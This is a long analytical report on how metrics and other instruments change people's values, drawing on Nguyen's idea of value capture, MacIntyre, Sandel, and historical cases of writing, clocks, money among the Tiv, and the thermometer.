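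Practices need institutions, as medicine needs hospitals to last, and hospitals have to pursue money and standing. MacIntyre thinks this leaves every practice open to corruption, which happens when the pursuit of such external goods crowds out the goods internal to the practice. He does not despise external goods, and he allows the standards of a practice to change as practitioners come to understand their work better. A metric such as a ranking counts as a threat in this account because it distributes an external good, prestige, and can lead people to forget what the prestige was supposed to be for.

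### Valuing a thing in the wrong way

Elizabeth Anderson and Michael Sandel argue that the fault lies in a person's attitude towards the thing she values. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that goods differ in how people ought to value them, as well as in how much. It is proper to love one's children, respect one's colleagues and admire great paintings, whereas a hammer is only for use. Someone who values a friend only for being useful misunderstands friendship, even if she finds the friend very useful.

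Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) bases an objection to markets on a similar idea. He separates two complaints. The complaint about fairness is that poverty may leave people with little real choice, and it disappears once they bargain on equal terms. The complaint about corruption is that putting a price on something can degrade it by encouraging people to value it in a lower way than it deserves, and this complaint remains even when the terms are equal. One of his cases is a Dallas scheme that paid children two dollars for every book they read. The children may read more but also learn to regard reading as a chore done for pay. Sandel likewise holds that parents in Haifa came to treat the fine as a fee, an interpretation that the researchers there could neither confirm nor rule out.

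Both books are about markets, and a step count is not a price, so applying them to metrics requires a further argument. The connection is that prices and metrics both make unlike things interchangeable. A child paid two dollars per book earns the same amount whichever book they read, and a thousand steps around a car park add as much to the total as a thousand by the river.

### A historian and her citations

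A historian might enter the field to learn how villagers lived through a famine, but twelve years later choose subjects by how many citations she expects and judge her finished articles by how many they receive. Each of the three accounts gives a different reason to think something has gone wrong here, and if the story changed slightly, their verdicts would differ.

Suppose a scholar's work now bores her, as Nguyen's bored him when he followed the journal rankings. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he describes the papers that high-status journals wanted as technical work on arcane issues. He grants that some of it is very valuable, but says it was the wrong work for him. MacIntyre would ask whether the papers were good philosophy. If they were, their author's boredom would not show that anything had corrupted the practice.

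Suppose that the historian is thriving. She enjoys pursuing the metric, sleeps well and doesn't want to return to her work on the famine. Nguyen's argument has little force in her case. He could say she was lucky to adopt a ready-made value that happened to suit her, but he would struggle to show that she is worse off. MacIntyre's objection still applies. If she no longer cares whether her articles improve anyone's understanding of the past, she has lost the goods of her discipline, and her colleagues have lost a contributor to it, even if she is happy.

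Suppose further that citations tracked quality perfectly, so that she could raise her count only by writing excellent history. Readers would then lose nothing. MacIntyre could still say that she herself misses out on the internal goods, and that she will cut corners as soon as she can do so without hurting her count. Anderson and Sandel could object even if she never got that chance, because she treats the villagers' lives as material for a score when they deserve attention and respect.

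Nguyen and MacIntyre differ over the reverse case, in which the historian ignores citations, finds archives tedious and decides that lively speculation suits her better. She has learned something from experience about how well her goals fit her temperament, and she has acted on it as Millgram recommends. MacIntyre holds that newcomers to a practice must accept the authority of its standards before they are fit to criticize them. Her boredom may mean that a standard is wrong for her, or only that she has not yet learned to see its point. Nguyen partly allows for this, since he agrees that novices need long immersion and other people's guidance to find the value in an activity, but for him the final test is how her own life goes.

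The case also shows the limits of the objection from wrong valuing. A citation acknowledges that one scholar has used another's work, and a historian who is delighted when a colleague builds on her findings is not valuing her work in a low way. The problem arises when citations are added up, because one that refutes her work then counts as much as one that builds on it. It is also not obvious that influence on other historians is an external good in MacIntyre's sense, because it is hard to see how anyone could have it without doing history.

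### Does the argument about fit hold up?

Nguyen accepts the obvious objection that values always come from outside, from parents, teachers, religions and friends. A friend taught him to love jazz, and at first he loved it in the way she did, but he thinks she would have been disappointed if his reasons had still matched hers ten years later. He objects when a person goes on using a value exactly as she found it. That reply is sound, but it means that the fault is not unique to metrics. A strict religious order can give a novice rules as fixed as any step count. Nguyen acknowledges that value capture takes other forms and treats metrics as the starkest.

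The objection that a worse fit is an empirical matter is harder to answer. The paper does not measure how well captured people live compared with others. It relies on Millgram's account, the history of how institutions use numbers, and Nguyen's own experience. His experience is instructive, but people whom a metric suited have less reason to write about it. Etkin's findings on enjoyment give the claim some support, though none of her experiments lasted longer than a day.

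People can hold values that suit them badly even when no metric has captured them. Nguyen says he avoided most exercise for the first two decades of his life because he thought it meant running miles on a treadmill to burn calories, though no device had captured him. When he did take up climbing, he started from the standard difficulty scale and, by living with it, found out what he wanted instead. A metric can thus be something to try out, as practical induction requires. The claim that capture does harm depends on its stopping people from noticing or acting on a bad fit. One reason to think it does, according to Nguyen, is that people pay little attention to whatever their values leave out. But he eventually noticed his own boredom, which suggests that capture may delay the correction more than it prevents it.

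Defenders of gamification, the use of points, levels and other game features in ordinary life, think that capture can help people. Nguyen draws this argument from the game designer Jane McGonigal, who argues in *Reality Is Broken* (2011) that game-like features can make monotonous tasks fun. People buy a step counter or use Duolingo, a language-learning app that awards points, because they have already decided to exercise or learn Spanish and know that they are likely to give up. The points motivate them on evenings when their own reasons aren't enough. They then do more of what they had decided to do, so the points seem to increase their control over their lives.

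Nguyen grants that this often works and that the extra motivation may be worth having. But he argues that the resulting values fit the person less well, which buyers tend to overlook because the benefit is so clear. *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, a reply to an early version of his paper, argues that he looks for reflection at the wrong time, because a woman who thinks about her health and then buys a counter has reflected in advance, like someone who settles on the same breakfast every day. The reply adds two conditions, that she took up the metric willingly and that she checks from time to time whether her reasons still hold. But if she meets the second condition, she is close to what Nguyen calls controlled use of a proxy, which he does not object to.

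The two sides still differ about how easy it is to stay in control. A target motivates the walker only if she rarely reconsiders it, but the less she reconsiders it, the less likely she is to notice when it stops helping her. A fixed review every few months, if she kept to it, would preserve most of the motivation and still give her a good chance of noticing. The people who told Nguyen that they had forgotten why they put on a Fitbit evidently had not kept up such reviews.

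Coordination can also be worth the loss of fit, as Nguyen himself says of carbon and vaccination targets. He says he is not trying to show that value capture is always wrong, and he describes it as a trade between efficiency and fine tuning. The reply to his paper questions whether scale is a good guide to when the trade is worthwhile, and argues that he shows only a loose correlation. This objection has some merit, since large religions and political movements have coordinated millions of people around words as vague as "freedom", leaving each group to work out what the word meant locally. The need to add up and audit results across many places seems to be what makes a value rigid, and a small firm with a demanding investor may feel that need as strongly as a government does.

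MacIntyre and Sandel would be less ready to treat the change as a trade-off, since they think a gain in efficiency does not simply make up for a degraded good. Nguyen thinks it sometimes does, and the practical difficulty is limiting the metric's influence once people have accepted it for good reasons. The historian's department may have to count citations to defend its budget, and she may have to help with the counting without judging her own work by the result. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that when *The Score* asks how to stop playing somebody else's game, Nguyen writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

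## Did writing, clocks and money corrupt older standards or create better ones?

People complained that instruments were corrupting their standards long before law school rankings. In one of Plato's dialogues, a legendary king makes this complaint about writing. Factory workers resented the clock, and Nigerian elders cursed money. Yet few people today would give up these instruments, so a defender of metrics can reply that worries about rankings and step counts will look just as quaint in a hundred years. Whether that reply is convincing depends on what happened in the three cases.

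### Writing and the sworn word

In eleventh-century England, people who wanted to know who owned a field usually asked those who remembered. In *Tenacious Letters*, Clanchy describes how a traditionalist of the time ranked evidence. A man's own word, heard by reliable witnesses, was best, the word of a messenger carrying his master's ring or knife was second, and writing was third. People often marked a gift of land with an object. The archives of Durham cathedral hold a broken knife that symbolizes a gift Stephen de Bulmer made in the middle of the twelfth century. A parchment label on the handle gives the details, but Clanchy thinks people at the time considered the knife at least as important a record as the label.

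England already had written title deeds before the Norman Conquest of 1066, but afterwards the sworn verdict of local jurors overrode every other kind of proof, written or oral, as Clanchy explains in *From Memory to Written Record*. The written results of the survey behind Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's record of landholding, also drew their authority from oaths. The survey probably took evidence from more than 60,000 witnesses in 1086.

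Over the next two centuries, documents replaced the oath as proof. Clanchy's introduction to the book reports that about 2,000 charters and royal letters survive from Anglo-Saxon England, compared with tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. He estimates that clerks may have written eight million charters in that century for smallholders and serfs alone. English courts came to require written evidence of an agreement, and dismissed a plaintiff's unsupported claim as his "bare word". Under Edward I, who reigned from 1272 to 1307, royal attorneys challenged the great lords to show by what warrant (*quo warranto*) they held their privileges. In many cases the attorneys argued that a lord needed a specific statement in a charter. Few lords had one, so nearly all stood to lose something. In the 1290s the government suspended the cases and conceded that possession "from time out of mind"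 was a legitimate claim, but the principle that property rights depend on documents survived. In Rescher's terms this was a restandardization, because people still wanted to know who rightly owned the land but had changed the test for it.

Some people objected early to relying on written evidence. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the word of three bishops outweighed a letter from the pope, which they called a sheepskin blackened with ink and weighted with a lump of lead. They had reason to distrust documents, because most people could not read a charter, many charters were false, and a court could not question a parchment as it could a witness. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* quotes Clanchy's view that the greatest period for forging documents in England was the century after the Conquest, when old monasteries had to convince the newcomers of their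 ancient privileges.

Plato had made that last point some fifteen centuries earlier. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that it would have the opposite effect. People would rely on external marks instead of exercising their memories, and by reading many things without a teacher they would seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that written words, like painted figures, look alive but can't answer questions. Plato judged whether a person knew something by whether he could explain and defend it in conversation. Thamus feared that people would accept having read about it instead. They would go on praising wisdom but use an easier test to judge who had it, which is also how application capture works.

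Writing brought gains as well. English serfs came to use charters to transfer property to one another, and a written title could outlast its witnesses. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt claim much larger effects for writing in ancient Greece. They argue that once the Greeks had written down the poems of Homer and Hesiod, readers could compare old stories and notice that they conflicted. Around 500 BC the writer Hecataeus declared that the stories of the Greeks were many and, in his opinion, ridiculous. Goody and Watt argue that this kind of criticism led people to separate history from myth, and that writing also encouraged formal logic, because people could examine written words and arguments apart from any conversation. They connect literacy with democracy too, noting that 6,000 citizens had to write a man's name on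 pieces of pottery before the Athenians could banish him. David Olson reads their paper as making literacy a primary factor in the rise of civilization, though Goody and Watt concede that the evidence may never settle how far the alphabet caused these changes.

They also describe what people lost. An oral society forgets the parts of its tradition that it no longer needs, so the tradition keeps fitting the present. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, people explained their seven divisions by saying that the founder had had seven sons. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later people said that he had had five. The Tiv of Nigeria settled rights and duties in court by reciting their ancestry, and British officials wrote the genealogies down to help future administrators. Forty years later, officials still relied on those lists, but the Tiv insisted that they were wrong. The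 Tiv had unknowingly kept adjusting their genealogies as relations between groups changed, and neither side understood why they disagreed. English custom had been adaptable in the same way, since, as Clanchy observes, people could depart from unwritten precedent without noticing.

Scholars now argue mostly over how much effect writing had by itself. Most people learn to read at school, so a study that compares readers with non-readers usually also compares the schooled with the unschooled. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it from one another, without schools. Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks that earlier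 researchers had used as signs of abstract thought (*Literacy without Schooling*, 1978). People with more years of formal schooling did better, but men who knew only the Vai script did no better than men who could not read.

Scribner and Cole then found that the Vai used writing mainly for letters, and designed tests of the skills involved. They taught people a simple racing game played on a striped board and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, both in person and in a dictated letter. Vai literates gave far more of the necessary information. They tended to begin by saying what kind of game it was, just as writers of Vai letters begin by stating their purpose. Experienced readers were also better at understanding recorded sentences that a speaker had broken into separate syllables, as words are written in the Vai script. So literacy did improve people's skills, but mainly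 skills close to those they used in reading and writing.

This result weakens any claim that learning to read an alphabet is enough to teach people logic. It does not show that writing has only small effects everywhere, and Scribner and Cole expected broader ones where people use writing for many purposes. *Does reading make you smarter?* argues that extreme interpretations of their work discouraged further research. Historians have similar doubts about inferring social change from the number of documents. Better storage may explain some of the growth in surviving charters, and *The transformation of Norman charters in the twelfth century* calls the relationship between social change and written records complex. People who claim that writing corrupted standards and people who claim that it civilized them may both be attributing to writing effects that came from courts and schools.

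### Clocks and the day's work

The historian E. P. Thompson's *Time, Work-Discipline and Industrial Capitalism* (1967) describes how English workers came to judge their labour by the clock. Before that, Thompson argued, most people's work was task-oriented. They milked when the cows needed milking, fished when the tide allowed, and stopped when the task was done. They also measured time by tasks. Thompson mentions that people in Madagascar might call half an hour "a rice-cooking". English weavers and other craftsmen who controlled their own hours often did little on Monday, which they called Saint Monday, and worked very long days towards the end of the week.

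An employer who pays by the day has a reason to care about minutes. Thompson wrote that people no longer passed time but spent it. He quoted the rules of the Crowley ironworks, from about 1700, whose owner deducted from a man's hours any time he spent in taverns, smoking, singing, reading the news or quarrelling. Preachers and schoolteachers taught punctuality as a virtue. Thompson opened his article with Daniel Defoe's story of an old wheelwright who was paid by the week. When a neighbour found him mending a cart and wished God's speed to his labour, the old man answered that he didn't care whether God sped it or not, since it was day-work. Because he was paid for his time, he had no reason of his own to want the cart mended soon.

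People complained about timekeeping long before there were factories. In a fragment of Roman comedy that ancient scholars attributed to Plautus, a hungry man curses whoever set up the first sundial. He says that when he was a boy his belly was his clock, and the best one, but now he cannot eat until the sun permits. Factory workers objected as much to their employers' control of the clocks as to being timed. Thompson cites a memoir of a Dundee mill where the managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and where workers were afraid to carry a watch.

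Once workers could check the time, they used it to make their own demands. The movement for a ten-hour day, which won an Act of Parliament in 1847 for women and young people in textile mills, needed an agreed way of counting hours. Later generations of workers struck for overtime pay. Thompson had mixed views of these gains. By his account, workers had accepted their employers' categories and learned to fight within them. Someone who already measures labour in hours will see a ten-hour limit as a plain improvement, but Thompson thought workers had gained it by giving up an older idea of the working day.

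Thompson thought that people lost the easy mixture of work and ordinary life, in which a craftsman could stop to talk without cheating anyone. He also worried that if machines gave people more free time, they might try to fill every hour usefully instead of enjoying it. He did not propose going back, and he pointed out that the old way survived in some places. A mother of small children still works largely by the task rather than by the clock, because she has to respond whenever a baby cries.

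The geographers Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift, in *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'* (1996), argue that Thompson treated several things that can change separately as one process: how far people keep the same hours as each other, how regular their routines are, and how closely they coordinate with others. A village may coordinate its market day precisely while its families keep very different hours. Their later book, *Shaping the Day* (2009), assembles evidence that people in England and Wales used clock time in everyday life for centuries before the factories. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Time and Work in England 1750–1830* (2000), reconstructed working hours from court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at particular times. He concluded that people came to work more hours in a year, mainly because they gave up Saint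 Monday and many holidays, while the length of the working day changed little.

These findings weaken the simple story that employers imposed clock time on people who had lived without it, but they do less to weaken Thompson's claim about standards. People can know the time and arrange to meet by it without treating hours worked as the measure of their work. The old wheelwright's neighbour presumably knew the hour as well as he did, and still thought the point of the job was the cart.

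### Money and the Tiv

The Tiv, whose genealogies the British wrote down, are also the best-known case of money changing an older way of valuing things. The American anthropologist Paul Bohannan worked among them around 1950 and described their economy in essays published in 1955 and 1959. He reported that they sorted goods into three ranked spheres. The lowest held everyday things such as yams, grain, chickens and cooking pots. The middle one held prestige goods, including cattle, slaves, a particular white cloth and brass rods. The highest held rights over people, especially women. A man usually married by giving a sister or another female ward to a family that gave him a wife in return.

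Among the Tiv, exchange within a sphere, such as yams for a chicken, had no moral significance, but exchange between spheres did. A man who managed to turn food into brass rods, or brass rods into a wife, won respect for his strong heart, while a man who traded in the other direction had to plead hardship or be ashamed. The Tiv could therefore say how many chickens a goat was worth, but they had no everyday price for comparing a goat with a marriage.

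British rule gave the Tiv a common measure of value. The colonial government demanded tax in coin, traders paid coin for food, and in 1927 the administration abolished exchange marriage and replaced it with bridewealth payments. A father might now receive the same shillings for his daughter that his wife got for yams, and Bohannan wrote that such a father felt he was trading down. Fathers tried to set the money aside to pay for their sons' marriages, but told Bohannan that it was very hard to keep money for one purpose. Traders were also taking food out of the region, and the elders forbade their wives to sell it, without much success. Bohannan reported that when the elders tried to explain what had gone wrong, they cursed money itself.

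The German sociologist Georg Simmel had given their complaint a general form in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). Money measures everything on one scale, so people become used to asking how much a thing costs and less used to asking what is particular about it. And because money can buy nearly anything, people easily come to want it for itself, which Simmel treated as the clearest example of a means turning into an end. His argument anticipates Nguyen's account of how people come to care about steps.

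But Simmel thought that money also made people freer. A peasant who owes his lord a fixed quantity of honey or poultry has to keep bees or hens. If the lord accepts cash, the peasant can raise what he likes, and the lord has less hold over how he lives. Money also lets people cooperate for one purpose without sharing anything else. Simmel's example was a German Protestant charity that both Lutherans and Calvinists could give to, although they would not have worshipped together. Money had a similar effect among the Tiv. Exchange marriage had given power to the senior men who controlled the wards, and a young man who could earn his own bridewealth depended on them less. The older order also treated slaves as goods and gave women little say in the exchange of wards, which matters to any case for regretting the loss of the three spheres.

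Simmel described the freedom that money brought as a loss as well as a gain, because it released people from particular obligations without giving them anything in particular to do. A peasant who sold his land for a good price had cash and liberty, but the cash could not give shape to his days as the farm had.

Anthropologists have since questioned nearly every part of Bohannan's explanation. Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch, who edited *Money and the Morality of Exchange* (1989), argue that Western writers credit money itself with the power to dissolve moral ties. In their view, the Tiv were reacting to the colonial taxes, new laws and wider market that arrived with the coins. They point out that other societies have adopted money without such a crisis. In a Malay fishing community that Janet Carsten describes in the book, men earned money by selling fish and women "cooked" it, as she put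 it, by spending it on food that the household ate together. Parry and Bloch suggest that many societies let people seek private gain as long as they then put some of it towards the lasting good of the family or community.

Jane Guyer's *Marginal Gains* (2004) objects that Bohannan described the spheres as if Tiv country were a closed economy. In the wider region, the goods in his different spheres look like goods on different trade routes, where people had long exchanged them for one another at a profit. If she is right, the old standard that money supposedly destroyed was partly a local view of a much more commercial world.

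Viviana Zelizer, an American sociologist, doubts that money imposes a single measure of value, even in a thoroughly commercial society. *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994) follows American households, charities and courts from the 1870s to the 1930s, when the federal government was making the currency more uniform. Families responded by setting money aside for particular uses, such as keeping rent and burial money in separate jars or envelopes. They also argued over whether a wife's allowance was a gift, a wage or her share. Shops and telegraph companies found ways to make cash look like a present. Zelizer also cites a study of prostitutes in Oslo who treated money differently depending on its source, spending welfare payments on rent and bills and earnings from prostitution on drink, drugs and clothes.

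By earmarking money, people can use a common measure without letting it determine what things are worth, but they don't always succeed. Zelizer's households had landlords and burial societies that expected regular sums, which probably helped them keep the jars separate. The Tiv fathers who tried to keep bridewealth for their sons' marriages were earmarking too, but they were trying to preserve a distinction that the new law had just removed.

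### Why the approval of later generations proves little

In all three cases an early complaint can now look mistaken, or at least badly exaggerated, but the kind of complaint matters. Some critics made predictions that later events could test. In the 1490s, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius advised monks to keep copying books by hand, arguing that parchment would last a thousand years and printed paper two hundred at most. Writing on parchment, an innovation the Canterbury party had mocked, was by then the established standard, and print was new. Early printed books have survived for over five hundred years, so Trithemius was wrong about the paper.

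King Thamus predicted that people who could write would stop training their memories, and the anthropologist Goody agreed. According to New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody thought that writing freed the mind from the problem of storage and let people stand back from a text and study it. The two describe much the same change but differ over whether it was good. Few readers today could recite an epic, and few of them mind, but that is little evidence against Thamus, because he worried that people would lose something without knowing it.

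The people who judge the change learned the new standard as children and use it to decide whether things have improved. They would probably approve of either an improvement or a corruption, so their approval does little to distinguish the two. If, for illustration, later generations approved of nine out of ten real improvements and eight out of ten corruptions, their approval should raise an observer's estimate that a change was an improvement from 50 per cent to only about 53. Approval would be much stronger evidence if people raised with a new standard commonly regretted corruptions, and one has to ask in each case whether they were in a position to.

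The heirs may still be right, and their bias doesn't show that the change was for the worse. Because of that bias, though, their regrets deserve more attention than their satisfaction. On the same figures, a generation that looks back with disapproval should lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 33. Thompson is worth reading partly because he lived, edited and published by the clock and still thought that people had lost something.

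When written proof displaces spoken proof, later readers also inherit a lopsided record, with plenty of evidence from people who used writing and very little from people who relied on speech. Clanchy set out to avoid "being prejudiced in favour of literacy" and said historians find this difficult because they work from written sources and their own education makes it hard to imagine that literacy is not a mark of progress. Medieval peasants left few records, so historians know little of what they valued, and Clanchy regarded whether they were better or worse off than modern labourers as a matter of opinion. He noted that a peasant had to understand plants, animals, seasons and a complicated social order to survive, and suggested that some modern academics may live in a smaller mental world.

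### The instruments that failed

Writing, clocks and money are all instruments that succeeded, which makes them a selective set of precedents. A fair test of the claim that worries about new instruments pass would start with every instrument that people accused of corrupting their standards, including those they later abandoned. Nobody has drawn up such a list, and the failures are harder to remember because people no longer use them.

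Societies have sometimes lost or abandoned such standards. The Mycenaean Greeks had a script that disappeared after the twelfth century BC. Goody and Watt attribute this to its narrow use by palace administrators, which meant that no one else needed it when the palaces fell. The Greeks then had no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet. In the 1790s the French revolutionary government introduced a ten-day week and a day of ten hours, each of a hundred minutes. It gave up compulsory decimal hours within a year, and Napoleon restored the ordinary calendar at the start of 1806. Workers had disliked having only one day of rest in ten. Their descendants, who rest at least one day in seven, do not think those workers were wrong to resist the change.

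The English system of payment by results is a closer parallel to modern metrics. From 1862 the government set elementary schools' grants largely by how many pupils passed an annual examination in reading, writing and arithmetic. Matthew Arnold, the poet and school inspector, reported that the system made teaching mechanical, and that schools could get children through the examination who couldn't really read, write or do sums. The government dismantled it in the 1890s, and historians of education have mostly sided with Arnold. If it had lasted, later teachers might have found his reports as quaint as Thamus's objections to writing.

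Payment by results also shows how much a judgment depends on when people make it. After five years, people saw it as a reform with some critics, and after forty, they saw it as a mistake. At their current age, people could judge the law school rankings either way.

### General media and scores

Even if the three cases did show that people were right to accept writing, clocks and money, that would not mean they are right to accept a ranking. People can use writing and money for many purposes, including some that nobody had in mind when writing and money first spread, whereas a ranking scores one kind of thing by one formula. Clocks lie between the two, because they measure only duration but people use them for many activities, from prayer to cooking.

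The difference affects how far people can correct the instrument's influence. Plato wrote down his case against writing, and readers could then agree with him. A law school dean who thinks a ranking's formula neglects service to the poor can't express that objection through a rank. The dean has to make it in words, and the school's place stays the same. Money is less expressive than writing, but Zelizer's families could still put it in different jars. A reader who weights a ranking's ingredients differently no longer has the ranking that employers and other applicants use.

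General media such as writing also leave open what is worth doing. The Vai used their script for letters, funeral accounts and family histories, but being able to write did not settle which funerals were well conducted. A law school ranking includes a judgment about which schools are better, and people who adopt the ranking adopt that judgment too. Its publisher can also revise the formula from year to year, whereas the alphabet has no owner who could change it that way.

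But this contrast can be overstated, because in all three histories the general medium had much of its effect through particular rules that people built on it. The English lords faced a threat from the royal argument that *only* a charter counted as a warrant, rather than from writing itself. Without that argument, they might have relied on both charters and memories for generations more. The clock changed the ironworker's idea of a day's work when his employer used it to calculate pay. Money troubled the Tiv most after the administration required them to use it to pay for a bride. These rules are much more like a ranking than writing or money is, because each made one simple thing the test of something complicated and had someone in authority behind it.

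If so, *quo warranto* is a better precedent for the law school ranking than the invention of writing. The people subject to the rule were powerful enough to resist it, and within a generation the government agreed that long possession could count alongside a charter. This outcome does not support the view that people eventually accept whatever instrument they are given. Applicants to law school have no comparable power over the publisher. The co-evolution view, on which norms and instruments always shape each other, needs an explanation of why some groups have more influence over that process than others.

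## Are norms always made together with their instruments?

If the co-evolution view is right, instruments have helped shape every standard people have held, so critics of metrics may have no standard independent of instruments to defend. A defender of rankings can then agree that rankings changed what law school applicants mean by a good school, and reply that the applicants' earlier idea formed in much the same way. Recent philosophy of technology and the history of the thermometer both give the view serious support.

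### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) give the fullest theory of this kind in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. They build on the American pragmatist John Dewey and define values as "evaluative devices" that people carry over from earlier experiences and to some extent share. On this account, privacy and fairness are lessons from past judgements that people try out on new cases, where they may not fit.

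Dewey thought that people start to reconsider when they meet an indeterminate situation, one that feels wrong before anyone can say what is wrong with it. They use the values they already have to pin down the problem, think of remedies and judge whether a remedy has worked. Dewey called this whole process, including trying out the remedy, inquiry. If the remedy fails, people may have to revise the value as well as the plan.

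Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with Jane, who has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob at lunch. She would like to eat them all, but she believes in sharing. On reflection, she decides that three slices for her and one for him is fair because she is hungrier. If this reading of fairness applies only to that lunch, they call it value dynamism. If many people keep reaching similar conclusions, until their society understands fairness as distribution by need, they call it value adaptation. Value emergence is rarer and happens when no existing value helps. For example, people with no idea of justice might tire of quarrels over food, find that sharing works better, and come to value it.

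In this theory, technology changes values mainly by creating indeterminate situations. In 2013 Google introduced Glass, glasses with a camera and an internet connection, and promised wearers control over their data. That fit an established idea of privacy but did not help the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date or in a locker room. Those people began to work out other ideas of privacy, including the expectation that strangers in public will leave each other alone. Van de Poel and Kudina treat the European "right to be forgotten" of 2014 as a value adaptation, which came after years of people losing jobs over old photographs and convictions that stayed online. Their example of emergence is sustainability, a term German foresters used in 1713 that became a worldwide concern only in the late twentieth century.

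The theory fits metrics quite well. Choosing a law school was difficult before there were rankings, and someone who learned to choose by rank had found a tool for making that choice. The theory also implies that people should give up the tool if it works badly.

### How technology changes morality

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, distinguish six ways that technology alters moral beliefs and practices. The table gives one of their examples of each, along with this report's own parallel from metrics.

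| What technology changes | Danaher and Sætra's example | A parallel with a metric |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body working after the brain has stopped, so people had to decide whether doctors may do this to preserve organs for donation | Applicants can sort every law school by one number |
| The cost of a decision | Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma | A dean can defend an appointment by pointing to citations, without arguing about quality |
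| Whom people can have relationships with | Online contact with distant people raises new questions, such as whether it is all right to stop replying without a word | A walker competes with strangers on a leaderboard |
| What people expect of each other | Email and smartphones have led many workplaces to expect prompt replies | Alumni expect a dean to explain a fall in rank |
| Who has power over whom | Car buyers who could compare prices online gained power over sellers, who became more honest | A magazine can raise or lower a law school's standing |
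| How people perceive a situation | Ultrasound lets parents see a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient | A walker comes to see a day of swimming as a day without exercise |

One technology can work in several of these ways, and its effects can spread to other norms. Danaher and Sætra cite Marina Adshade's argument that contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable. On her account, some of the people who took advantage of this had children anyway, and births outside marriage then lost some of their stigma too. Danaher and Sætra think ideologies, institutions and material conditions also shape the outcome.

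Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, add that a new technology usually affects morality through the concepts people use to describe what it makes possible. Ventilators kept some patients' hearts and lungs working after their brains had irreversibly stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published a report that helped get such patients classified as dead. The concept of brain death allowed doctors to disconnect them and take their organs for transplant. If people had gone on describing these patients as alive but beyond recovery, the same machines could have led to different rules.

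Hopster and colleagues also find it plausible that every genuine moral change alters the conditions in which people apply some moral concept, much as application capture alters the conditions in which the walker applies her concept of health. Concepts can also slow change, as when someone insists that health never meant steps and so gives the walker a reason to distrust her step count.

### How people learned to measure temperature

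The best example of an instrument and a concept correcting each other is the thermometer and temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang told their history in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU lecture notes of the same title follow his argument. Early thermometers had no common scale. The notes quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman marked degrees by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

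Thermometer makers later marked where the liquid stood in freezing and in boiling water and divided the distance between into a hundred equal parts. But thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between the two marks. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. To decide between them, makers needed to know how evenly each liquid expands as it warms, and nobody could measure that without a thermometer already known to be right.

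The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided the circle by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, whatever the density of the air. This showed that the air thermometer was more consistent, not that it was correct. In 1837, Claude Pouillet had found that thermometers working on different principles nearly agreed in extreme cold. According to the NYU notes, he used an electrical thermometer that agreed with the air thermometer and put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that figure.

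Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration. People begin with a method they suspect is imperfect and use its results to improve it. One of his examples is Fahrenheit's attempt to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, where the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating. Suppose the mixture would settle at 60 degrees if the vessel had no effect, and each reading is four-fifths of that figure plus one-fifth of the vessel's starting temperature. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture reads 58. Starting it at 58 gives 59.6, and starting it at 59.6 gives 59.92. The experimenter gets closer to 60 each time without already knowing the answer.

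The concept of temperature developed in a similar way. People began with sensations of hot and cold, then built thermoscopes, which showed that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much, and then thermometers, which had scales. They had reason to trust the first thermoscopes because these mostly agreed with what they felt. Later they used the instruments to correct their sense of touch, which can be badly wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Chang compares this self-correction to wearing scratched glasses that still let him see well enough to find the scratches.

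### Why "always" does not mean "never corrupt"

Even if all norms change with their instruments, a change that a metric sets off can still be corruption. Every child's character forms under the influence of adults, but some adults are a bad influence. If instruments had a part in every change of standard, they had a part in the corruptions as well as the improvements, so knowing that an instrument was involved would not change the odds of corruption. And if a metric's involvement can't make a change bad because such involvement is normal, it can't make a change good either. Someone who praises the rankings for giving applicants better information must therefore have some other test of a good change, and the rankings may fail it.

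The philosophers who developed these theories avoid this mistake. Danaher and Sætra say they describe changes in what people believe to be good and right, without judging whether those beliefs are true. Dewey distinguished wanting something from its being worth wanting. In a passage that van de Poel and Kudina quote, he wrote that the fact that "something is desired only raises the question of its desirability".

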